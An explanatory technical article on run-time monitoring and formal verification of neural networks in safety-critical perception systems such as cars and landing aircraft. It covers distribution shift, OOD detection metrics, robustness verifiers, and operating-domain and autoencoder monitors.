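# Run-time monitoring of deep neural networks

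## What a run-time monitor is and what it watches for

A run-time monitor is a component that watches a trained neural network while it is in use and accepts its output, rejects it or raises an alarm, without knowing the right answer. Most of the methods were developed for perception, which turns camera or lidar signals into statements such as "pedestrian ahead", in cars, drones, aircraft and surgical robots. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes the purpose as catching a network's errors before they spread through the rest of the system. Engineers now also use monitors on large language models, where a monitor can check the model's internal values for signs of problems such as harmful intent.

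### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) and passes a new vector to the next layer. A network with three layers computes f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), where x might be the pixel values of an image. Training sets the constants inside the layers, called weights, which then stay fixed.

A layer consists of neurons. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) uses the simplest design, in which each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A neuron is on if its activation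 is above zero and off otherwise. For every image, the network produces these intermediate numbers as well as an answer, and a monitor can read the intermediate numbers.

A classifier ends with one score for each class it can name. The softmax function turns those scores, z₁ to zₖ, into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

The softmax function converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 for car, truck and bicycle into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Bishop (1995) explains in *Neural Networks* that, with suitable training, these outputs approximate the probability of each class given the input. A simple monitor, which Bishop describes with medical images in mind, accepts the classification if the largest probability reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a human expert.

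Softmax always divides a total of 100% among the classes it has, whatever the input. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it gave its top digit an average probability of 91%. The largest probability is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that the answer is correct, but it still carries some information, since it tends to be lower on wrong answers and strange inputs than on right answers.

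### Distribution shift

Developers usually test a network on images they held back from the training set, and the test score holds for images of that sort. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. In the notation used here, p(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and p(y|x) is how likely label y is to be correct for input x. The kinds of shift differ in which of these change.

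In a covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A pedestrian should still be labelled a pedestrian, but the pixels look quite different. Fog or a camera that has started to blur can cause the same kind of shift.

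A semantic shift, in the sense of a new class, introduces objects that belong to none of the classes the network was trained on. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. Cityscapes has no class for dogs, so any class the network assigns to the dog is wrong.

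Label shift changes the proportions of the classes, while the members of each class look the same as before. This happens, for example, when a car moves from a city full of cyclists to a region with few. Bishop gives a correction that needs no retraining, which is to divide each output by that class's share of the training data, multiply by its share in the new setting, and rescale so that the results add up to one. If half the training images showed a cyclist and the network gives "cyclist" a probability of 0.8, the corrected probability is about 0.17 on roads where one image in twenty shows a cyclist. The correction requires knowing the new proportions.

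In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct answer changes. For example, a new traffic law might reclassify people on electric scooters from pedestrians to vehicles. The images and the activations they produce would be the same as before, so no monitor that compares either with the training data could detect the change.

Papers use these names differently. Ferreira and colleagues call the dog a "novelty" and keep "semantic shift" for known things in unfamiliar form, such as a truck lying on its side, or pedestrians in winter coats when the training images were taken in summer. Hodge and colleagues use "label shift" for the arrival of a new class. Anyone comparing results between papers has to check how each one defines its terms.

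Networks also fail when the data hasn't shifted. The best image classifier that Ferreira and colleagues cited in 2024 got about 91% of the ImageNet test images right, so it was wrong on roughly one in eleven images of the kind it was built for. Attackers can also cause errors deliberately, for example by painting black lines on a road so that a network mistakes them for a lane.

### The missing right answer

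Software engineers have long used runtime verification, in which an engineer writes a rule about the system's state and separate code tests that rule as the system runs. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile factory robot that must not collide with a person. The engineers translate this requirement into two measurable quantities, the robot's braking distance and its distance to any obstacle a laser senses, and the monitor compares them.

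For a network that detects pedestrians, the equivalent rule would be that the network reports a pedestrian whenever one is present. To check this, the monitor would have to determine whether a pedestrian is present, and the car uses a neural network precisely because nothing simpler can do that. A laser can detect an object ahead, but it can't distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car must stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it need only slow down a little. A car that stopped for every object would be close to useless.

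A perception network can miss an object, report one that does not exist, put it in the wrong class or get its size wrong. On a test set, labels expose all of these errors. On the road there are no labels, so a monitor has to work from indirect evidence, which Cheng and colleagues sort into four types:

- Redundancy: another sensor, such as a lidar, disagrees with the camera.
- Domain knowledge: the output breaks a law of physics, as when a detected car jumps thirty metres between two frames.
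- Consistency over time: a pedestrian vanishes for one frame and then reappears.
- The network's own internals: the activations look unlike those that the training data produced.

Only the evidence from the network's internals is specific to neural networks; the rest would work for any perception software. None of this evidence is conclusive. For example, if the network misses the same pedestrian in every frame, its output is consistent but wrong.

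Evidence also takes time to gather. Cheng and colleagues consider a driving system that processes ten frames a second. At 50 km/h a car travels about 1.4 metres between frames, so if the monitor needs five frames of evidence, the car travels about seven metres before it starts to brake.

### The four parts of a monitor

Every monitor has an observed quantity, a stored description of what is normal for that quantity, a rule that decides when a departure from normal sets off the alarm, and a response. In a monitor for camera images, the observed quantity could be the average brightness of each frame, and the stored description could be the distribution of brightness across the training images. The rule might reject any frame whose brightness is more extreme than that of 99% of the training images, and the response might be to hand control to the driver. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches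 for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) use a check much like this one, based on brightness and three other image properties, to monitor a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft.

A monitor that checks a layer's activations instead of brightness has the same structure, but "normal" is harder to define because a layer produces hundreds of numbers that depend on one another.

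Guérin and colleagues point out that most research assumes developers have no examples of unsafe inputs when they build the monitor. They have only the training set, so the monitor stores a boundary around these normal inputs. Where developers can collect examples of what they want to catch, as they often can with harmful requests to a language model, the monitor can instead store a boundary between those examples and normal inputs.

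Research is spread very unevenly across the four parts. Ferreira and colleagues found that most of the literature deals with detecting unsafe predictions, and much less of it with where the safety requirement comes from or what the system should do after an alarm. This is a gap because an alarm protects people only if it leads to a response.

### Operating conditions, familiar data and correct answers

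A monitor's designer has to decide what the alarm is supposed to mean, and three boundaries compete for the role.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. The term comes from automated driving. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, has adapted it for machine learning components, and its version covers limits of environment, geography and time of day. Because the conditions are written down, a monitor can often check them with ordinary rules and sensors.

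An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that does not come from the distribution of the training data. Whether an input is OOD depends on the data, not on any particular network.

An out-of-model-scope (OMS) input is one on which a given network gives a wrong output, whether or not the input resembles the training data. Guérin and colleagues write f(x) for the network's output and Ω(x) for the correct one. The network's scope is the set of inputs for which f(x) = Ω(x), and all other inputs are OMS. Retraining the network changes its scope, even if the data and the ODD stay the same.

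Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to illustrate the difference between the three. Suppose a manufacturer builds a car for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside the ODD but counts as OOD. The trained network may also get a sign wrong that the training images cover well, because of how the training went. That sign is inside the ODD and in distribution, but it is OMS.

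A network can also classify an OOD image correctly and an in-distribution image wrongly. Guérin and colleagues increased the brightness of images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The network still recognizes one cat at four times the normal brightness, when the image is washed out and unlike the originals, but it mislabels one frog in an unaltered image. It is also hard to say where OOD begins, because accuracy falls from 94% on the originals to 80% at double brightness and 55% at triple, with no obvious place to draw a line. OMS has a clear boundary once labels are available, which is part of Guérin and colleagues' case for judging monitors by it.

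Training data may not match the ODD either. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images in a public runway dataset against the landing conditions they had specified, and only 7,868 met those conditions.

### Measuring a monitor

Two rates describe a monitor at a given alarm setting. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of the cases it should catch on which it raises an alarm. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of acceptable cases on which it raises one:

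detection rate = caught / (caught + missed)

false alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + acceptable cases let through)

Suppose a network processes 1,000 images and gets 50 wrong. A monitor raises an alarm on 40 of those 50 and on 95 of the other 950. Its detection rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is 10%, but about 70% of its 135 alarms are false. When errors are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. At ten frames a second, a false alarm rate of 1% means about six false alarms a minute.

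Most monitors produce a score, and the alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

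AUROC is useful for comparing methods because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but a deployed system needs one. Many papers therefore also report the false alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of good inputs the monitor rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the bad ones. Unlike AUROC, this figure depends on which group a paper calls "positive", and some papers fix the share of good inputs let through rather than the share of bad inputs caught. Hodge and colleagues want safety requirements written as a stated false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, rather than as a demand for "a robust OOD detector".

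### Where the idea came from

*Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) demonstrates a check for novel inputs on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. The method estimates how densely the training data fill each region of the input space and treats the network's output as unreliable where the density is low. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, show that this amounts to comparing the training distribution with a constant, which assumes that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely everywhere. This assumption fails on images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained density models on CIFAR-10, which then gave photographs of house numbers a higher density than the training images. Zhang and Wischik do not consider this a paradox. Numbers drawn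 from a narrow bell curve around zero also have a higher density, on average, under a wide bell curve around zero than the wide curve's own samples do.

Runtime verification of software and out-of-distribution detection in machine learning developed separately. Runtime verification took its name from a 2001 workshop, and some of its early tools were developed at NASA for spacecraft and rovers. The phrase "out-of-distribution detection" goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). The two traditions met in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, in which Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) recorded which neurons the training images switched on and built a monitor that warns when a new input produces an unfamiliar pattern. The paper's example is a scooter that the network classifies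 as a car.

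## Why verification before deployment is incomplete when the data shift

Engineers can prove some facts about a trained network before they deploy it. A proof covers every input in a stated set, whereas a test tries only a finite number of inputs. Run-time monitors are still needed because proofs cannot cover everything a car's camera might see. This is partly because such proofs would take too much computation, but mainly because engineers have no way to write down the set of images that matters.

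### Local robustness

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the output. It tries to prove that the condition holds for every allowed input or to find a counterexample, an allowed input that violates the condition, but it may run out of time before doing either.

For image classifiers the usual condition is local robustness. Let c(x) be the class that the network assigns to input x. The network is locally robust at x with radius ε if

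c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

Here xᵢ is one input number, such as the brightness of one pixel. The allowed inputs form a box around x in which every pixel may change by up to ε, independently of the others. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a typical ε is 2/255, or two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

This definition does not require the network's answer to be correct. If a network mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, a verifier may well prove that it makes the same mistake throughout the box. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness.

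A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how a proof works. Its input is one number, x, and it computes

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1)

s = h₁ − h₂

The network reports a pedestrian if the score s is above 0.2. At the test input x = 0.5, the score is 0.5, so the network reports one. It is locally robust at this input with ε = 0.2 if it also reports a pedestrian for every x between 0.3 and 0.7.

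A quick method bounds each neuron separately. Over this range, h₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and h₂ lies between 0 and 0.4, so s is at least 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. This bound is below the threshold, so the method can't show whether s stays above it. The bound is too low because h₁ equals 0.3 only at x = 0.3, and h₂ equals 0.4 only at x = 0.7.

An exact method checks each case. The first neuron is on over the whole range, while the second is off up to x = 0.5 and on above it. The score s is x when the second neuron is off and x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x when it is on. In both cases s lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so the network is robust at this radius. With ε = 0.4 the range would include x = 0.1, where the score is 0.1, and the verifier would return that input as a counterexample.

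### The cost of an exact check

The example had two cases because only one neuron could be either on or off. With n such neurons, there can be 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the general verification problem is NP-complete, so most computer scientists believe it has no fast general method.

Their argument starts from a known member of that family, called 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a whole list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU neuron can evaluate a clause whose three parts have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃:

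y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

Each clause gives 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 otherwise. The network outputs the sum of these results, which equals the number of clauses, m, only when every clause is true. Deciding whether the network can output m is therefore the same as solving the 3-SAT problem.

The Reluplex program avoids most of the cases in practice. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. During its search, it lets a neuron's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU rule, then repairs them. It splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the neurons determined the state of the rest.

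"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tests its verification program on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Proving one property, about an intruder that is far away and much slower, took 4.6 days of computing for 41 of the networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. Computing time also rose steeply with the range of inputs checked. Proving robustness around one input took 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1.

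Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs them on shared problems with time limits. Its main track grew from eight teams and 16 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to eleven teams and 24 sets in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108.

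The winner's results on six of the sets show how uneven the progress is:

| Problem set | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 300 neurons per network | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier, 138 million weights | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million weights | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers, under 80,000 weights | 123 | 0 | 77 |
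| Classifiers trained to be provable, hard cases | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Some of the ACAS Xu problems once took days to solve, and each now has a time limit of 116 seconds. The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to difficulty. Some VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few neurons undecided even in a huge network. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the transformer problems exclude images that a simple method could already verify.

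Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. One of them, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than any other tool. Some of those proofs may be wrong, because ACT gave wrong answers on two other sets, and few inputs in the transformer set have known counterexamples that could expose a faulty proof.

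### Small boxes around known images

The main limits of verification would remain even with faster verifiers, because a robustness proof covers only a small neighbourhood of an image that the developers already have. Doubling the brightness of an image moves a pixel from 100 to 200 on the 255-step scale, which is fifty times the change allowed at a radius of 2/255. Fog or dusk would also take an image far outside that neighbourhood.

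Making the boxes larger lowers accuracy as well as increasing computing time. Ladner and colleagues report results for CIFAR-10 networks trained specifically to make robustness provable. At a radius of 2/255, one such network classifies 83.5% of test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0%. At 8/255, a network of the same design classifies 57.2% correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5%. By comparison, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Guérin and colleagues' brightness experiment classifies 94% correctly.

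Some proofs deal with physical changes instead of independent changes to pixels, but the changes they cover are also very small. In the MetaRoom problem set, an indoor robot's camera moves or turns slightly, and the network must keep recognizing the same object. The winner settled 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, which a robot at walking pace covers in about seven millionths of a second.

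Each of these proofs holds for every input in its box, however often such inputs occur, so a shift in the data does not make it false. But after a shift, more inputs fall outside all the boxes, where no proof applies.

A car could in principle run a verifier on each new camera image, but at ten frames a second the verifier would have only a tenth of a second per image. The time limit for many of the competition's image problems is 100 seconds. Even an instant proof would show only that the network's answer stays the same under small changes to the image, not that the answer is correct.

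### No formula for a pedestrian

Proving in advance that a detector will report every pedestrian is as hard as checking on the road that it does. A verifier would need constraints on pixel values that define the set of images containing a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to write them.

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a network developed by Audi that computes from a camera image where the car should go next. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering hard to the left when the road bends sharply to the right. The condition on the output is easy to write as an inequality, but the condition on the input, that the road bends sharply to the right, is not. If the proof instead has to cover every possible combination of pixel values, the verifier finds counterexamples that look nothing like a camera image,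 such as pictures without any texture, and experts dismiss them.

In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues note that developers often specify the operational design domain incompletely and rely on the collected data to define the rest. A finite set of images gives examples of the domain but does not show where it ends.

Developers can verify a network against a shift they have anticipated by modelling the shift with a second network, a generator, and feeding its output to the first. In one VNN-COMP set, the generator produces the view from a taxiing aircraft, given the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers representing variation in the surroundings. The verifier then handles four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and it can express "two metres left of the centre line" as a simple range. The 2026 winner settled all 60 of these problems. In another set, a generator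 slants handwritten digits by varying amounts, and the winner settled all 72 problems about whether a classifier still classifies them correctly. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and someone still has to judge whether those resemble what a real camera would record.

Text classifiers raise a similar difficulty, because the inputs covered by verification may not match the sentences people type. The safeNLP benchmark tests small classifiers that could screen messages to a chatbot, for example to recognize when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, it takes several rewordings, turns every version into a vector of 30 numbers and uses the smallest box that contains those vectors. The classifier must give the same answer throughout the box. The winning verifier found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a point in a box need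 not correspond to any sentence a person could type. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box.

### Test accuracy after a shift

Without a proof, developers rely on the measured error rate. This does come with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that P is the distribution from which the test cases come, and that the developers draw n labelled cases independently after they have finished training. Let ê be the share of those cases that the network gets wrong, and err(P) its true error rate on cases from P. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

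err(P) ≤ ê + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

If the network gets 5% of 10,000 test images wrong and δ is 0.05, the added margin is 1.2 percentage points, so the developers can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most 6.2%.

But they want to know err(Q), the error rate under the distribution Q that the network meets in use. The argument therefore needs a further step, err(Q) = err(P), which is guaranteed if Q and P are the same. This step fails under shift. Suppose one image in ten now comes from a night-time road, where the network is wrong 40% of the time, and the rest look like the test images. The error rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%, above the supposed limit of 6.2%. Testing on more daytime images would shrink the margin of 1.2 points, but it would not reveal the problem.

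A weaker bound survives the shift:

err(Q) ≤ err(P) + d(P, Q)

Here d(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of cases. The bound holds because the cases that the network gets wrong form one such set. The bound is rarely useful for images. For example, if day and night pictures are easy to tell apart, d is close to 1, and the bound allows an error rate of up to 100%.

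The traffic sign networks in VNN-COMP, for example, were trained on German signs and also tested on Belgian and Chinese ones, using only the classes that exist in the German data. One network got 3.6% of the German signs wrong, 11.8% of the Belgian ones and 18.5% of the Chinese ones. Nobody could have predicted the Belgian and Chinese error rates from the German one, however precisely it was measured.

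Cheng and colleagues argue in their 2018 paper on activation patterns that the test set for autonomous driving will very probably differ from the real world, which makes any claim based on probabilities hard to certify. The same caution applies to monitors. Cheng and colleagues report what share of their monitor's alarms coincide with misclassifications, and they assume that this share stays the same in use only if the data do not shift.

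### A proof whose assumption a monitor checks

For the Audi network, Cheng and colleagues combined a proof with a monitor. They cut the network at a layer close to the output and verified only the layers after the cut. This made the problem small enough for exact methods and replaced millions of pixel values with a short vector of activations as the input.

The proof needs a set of vectors that can occur at the cut. Engineers could calculate a set guaranteed to contain the result of every possible image, but it would include the results of random noise and would usually be too large to prove anything useful. Cheng and colleagues instead ran the training images through the network and recorded the range of values each neuron took. If a neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof assumes it stays in that interval. They sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring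 neurons, because the separate intervals allowed too many combinations.

They dealt with the missing formula by training a small classifier to read the activations at the cut and decide whether the road bends to the right. Write a(x) for the vector of activations at the cut, and t for the layers after it, so that the whole network computes f(x) = t(a(x)). Let S be the recorded set, let h(v) = 1 mean that the small classifier recognizes a right bend in the vector v, and let B be the set of forbidden outputs, such as steering far to the left. The argument is then:

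Proved before deployment: for every v in S with h(v) = 1, t(v) is not in B.

Checked by the monitor for each image x: a(x) is in S.

Conclusion: if h(a(x)) = 1, then f(x) is not in B.

Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning, because the proof guarantees a result under an assumption it does not prove. Here the monitor checks that assumption for each image.

The two-neuron network from earlier could be the last part of a larger network. The number x is then an activation at the cut, and it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 over the training images. The calculation above proves that the score stays above 0.2 throughout that range. If a new image produces x = 0.9, the monitor correctly raises an alarm, because the score of 0.1 is below the threshold. An image that produces x = 0.75 also triggers an alarm, although its score of 0.25 is above the threshold. An alarm means that the proof does not cover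 the image, whether or not the output is wrong.

Using data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, Cheng and colleagues proved that the Audi network cannot suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right, provided that the assumptions hold. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on in a right bend, and they suspected that the network itself was the reason. For other properties, they did not reach the proof stage. A classifier meant to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance, probably because the layers near the output had already discarded that information.

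The proof does not cover the layers before the cut. Suppose that unusual light makes those layers turn a right bend into activations typical of a left bend. The vector lies inside S, so the monitor raises no alarm. The small classifier does not detect a right bend, so the proof does not apply, and the rest of the network steers left. Cheng and colleagues account for such misses by weakening the guarantee to a probability of 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the classifier fails to recognize it. But developers have to estimate γ from labelled images, so the estimate depends on the same assumption as test accuracy. If the data shift, γ can grow without any change in the proof or any alarm from the monitor.

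The network can also produce wrong outputs while every activation stays within its recorded range, because the proof excludes only the outputs in B. For example, the proof does not rule out driving straight on in a right bend, which could put the car in the ditch.

Enlarging S makes the assumption fail less often but makes the proof harder. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) describes deploying monitors of this general kind on a laboratory race track, where small changes in lighting could cause too many false alarms because the training images were only a finite sample of the intended conditions.

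Changes to the network also require new proofs. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) describes an experiment with a one-tenth-scale car. The researchers verified only the layers after the convolutional layers, which process the image first, because the tools could not handle more. When they adjusted the network, reusing the recorded ranges reduced the work of verifying it again to less than a tenth of the original. That makes it practical to keep a conditional proof up to date, though the proof still does not cover the early layers.

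### Controllers with few inputs

Verification researchers can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that many networks don't take images as input. Each ACAS Xu network takes five named inputs, which are distances, angles and speeds, so engineers can write "the intruder is directly ahead" as a set of inequalities. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in such a situation, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can rule out a fault between the tested points. The verifier also found an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

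A proof can cover every state a controller might encounter within fixed limits. Ladner and colleagues describe a problem set called Cersyve, which contains control tasks with two to six state variables. The verifier has to show that every state the network labels safe respects the safety limits, and that the system never leaves the safe states once it is in them. The winning verifier settled all 12 problems, six with proofs and six with counterexamples. In another set, on the stability of a simulated quadrotor under a neural controller, the winner settled all 80 problems, 68 of them with proofs.

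For such a controller, a change in how often different states occur does not matter, because the proof covers all of them, but a change in the physical system does. The quadrotor proofs use a small network trained to imitate the aircraft's motion, so they may no longer apply if the real aircraft carries a heavier load or has a damaged rotor. Monitoring is still useful here and much easier than with images. A monitor can compare a few measured quantities with the ranges stated in the proof, and the aircraft's actual motion with the motion the model predicts.

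## Checking inputs and operating conditions before the network runs

A neural network that processes camera images can also have a monitor that checks whether a few quantities are within stated ranges, if other sensors measure those quantities. Neither this monitor nor one that examines only the image needs access to the network, so both work even if a supplier keeps the network's weights secret. Both can reject an input before the network processes it.

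### The landing cone

Dario and colleagues built a monitor of this kind for their runway network, whose output the aircraft would use to work out its own position. Their operational design domain has four conditions. The runway has distinctive painted markings, the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, nothing hides any part of that runway, and the weather is clear and the time of day is daylight. The cone itself is a set of limits on six numbers:

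| Quantity | What it describes | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | How far the aircraft still is from the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | How steep the line down to the runway is | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | How far the aircraft is to the left or right | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | Tilt to one side | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | Nose up or down | −8° to 0° |
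| Yaw | Nose left or right | −10° to 10° |

Satellite positioning can supply the first three numbers, and inertial sensors the last three. The monitor accepts an image only if all six are in range. Because two of the limits are angles, the permitted space narrows towards the runway. If distance and angle are measured from the same point on the ground, the permitted height is about 210 to 370 metres at three nautical miles and about 6 to 10 metres at the near end.

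Suppose an aircraft is two nautical miles out on a perfect path, but a gust rolls it to 12°. The monitor rejects the image, even though the network might well have found the runway in it. The alarm means only that the aircraft has left the conditions for which engineers built the network. However, the rule is simple enough for engineers to verify and certify.

The monitor checks only the cone, not the other conditions. The dataset of synthetic pictures does not record weather or lighting, so the monitor could not check for "clear daylight". When Dario and colleagues added artificial fog and blur to the test pictures, the recorded position and attitude of the aircraft stayed the same, so the monitor could not detect the change. An ODD monitor covers only the conditions that somebody has specified and a sensor measures.

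A fixed rule also reacts only after the aircraft has crossed a limit. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes how to learn a monitor that predicts, from a sequence of observations, whether a system is about to leave its ODD. The paper defines the ODD as the conditions under which using the network does not endanger the system, so the monitor has to learn the boundary from examples.

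### Brightness, saturation, entropy and edges

Fog may be visible in the image even when no sensor measures it. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, developed a method for checking the image itself, intended for future air taxis. Dario and colleagues adapted the method to runway images.

The method reduces each image to four numbers: brightness, saturation, entropy and edge amount. In their usual definitions, brightness is the average pixel value, and saturation is the strength of the colours, with grey at zero. Entropy measures how widely the pixels spread over the brightness levels. It equals −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of pixels at level k, and ranges from 0 for a blank image to 8 for one that uses all 256 levels equally. Edge amount is the share of pixels on a sharp change in brightness.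 Blur removes edges, sensor noise adds them, and fog tends to lower both saturation and edge amount.

For each property, the engineers calculate the value for every training image and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. (Entropy fits after division by 8.) Its density is proportional to

xᵃ⁻¹ (1 − x)ᵇ⁻¹

where a and b control where the peak lies and how narrow it is. One simple way to choose them uses the mean m and the variance v of the training values:

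k = m(1 − m)/v − 1, a = mk, b = (1 − m)k

In an invented example, brightness has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Then k = 0.25/0.01 − 1 = 24, so a and b are both 12. In this distribution, 1% of values lie below 0.273 and 1% lie above 0.727, and the engineers store those two numbers as limits. A picture taken towards a low sun, with an average brightness of 0.76, triggers the alarm and is rejected. A picture at 0.70 passes this check but is still rejected if it fails any of the other three.

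With 1% cut off at each end, each check rejects 2% of ordinary images. The four together reject between 2% and 8%, depending on how much their rejections overlap. These figures assume that the curves fit and that the training images represent the whole domain. The second assumption is doubtful here because Dario and colleagues' 6,410 training images show only 22 runways, and pictures of one runway look much alike. An image of a desert airfield might therefore trigger the alarm even in perfect weather.

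The method also misses many abnormal inputs. If glare turns a twentieth of the frame pure white and leaves the rest at 0.5, the average brightness rises only to 0.525, well within the limits, even if the white patch covers the only relevant vehicle. Because the monitor checks each property separately, it also accepts combinations of values that never occurred in training, as long as each value is within its own limits.

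The meaning of an image can change with little or no effect on its brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. Turning a street scene upside down changes none of the four, and adding a dog to the road barely changes them. To detect the dog, a monitor needs some representation of what the image contains.

### Autoencoders and the copying error

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input through a bottleneck. Its first half, the encoder, compresses an image x into a short list of numbers called the code. Its second half, the decoder, turns the code back into an image x̂. Training minimizes the copying error,

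r(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where n is the number of pixel values. The code is too short to store every pixel, so the autoencoder has to exploit regularities in the training images. An image without those regularities should come out badly copied, and the monitor raises an alarm when r(x) passes a threshold.

Suppose the training images have two pixels, which always have the same value, between 0.3 and 0.7. Each image can then be encoded as one number, the average of its pixels. The image (0.6, 0.6) is reconstructed perfectly. The image (0.9, 0.1) is reconstructed as (0.5, 0.5), with a mean squared error of 0.16, and the monitor flags it. But (0.95, 0.95) is also reconstructed perfectly, so the monitor misses it, although it is far brighter than anything in training.

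Denouden, Salay and colleagues describe the same weakness in real autoencoders in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018). To address it, they also measure how far an image's code lies from the codes of the training images. In the two-pixel example, a code of 0.95 would stand out because the training codes range from 0.3 to 0.7. The weakness matters for fog because a smooth grey picture can be easier to copy than a sharp one.

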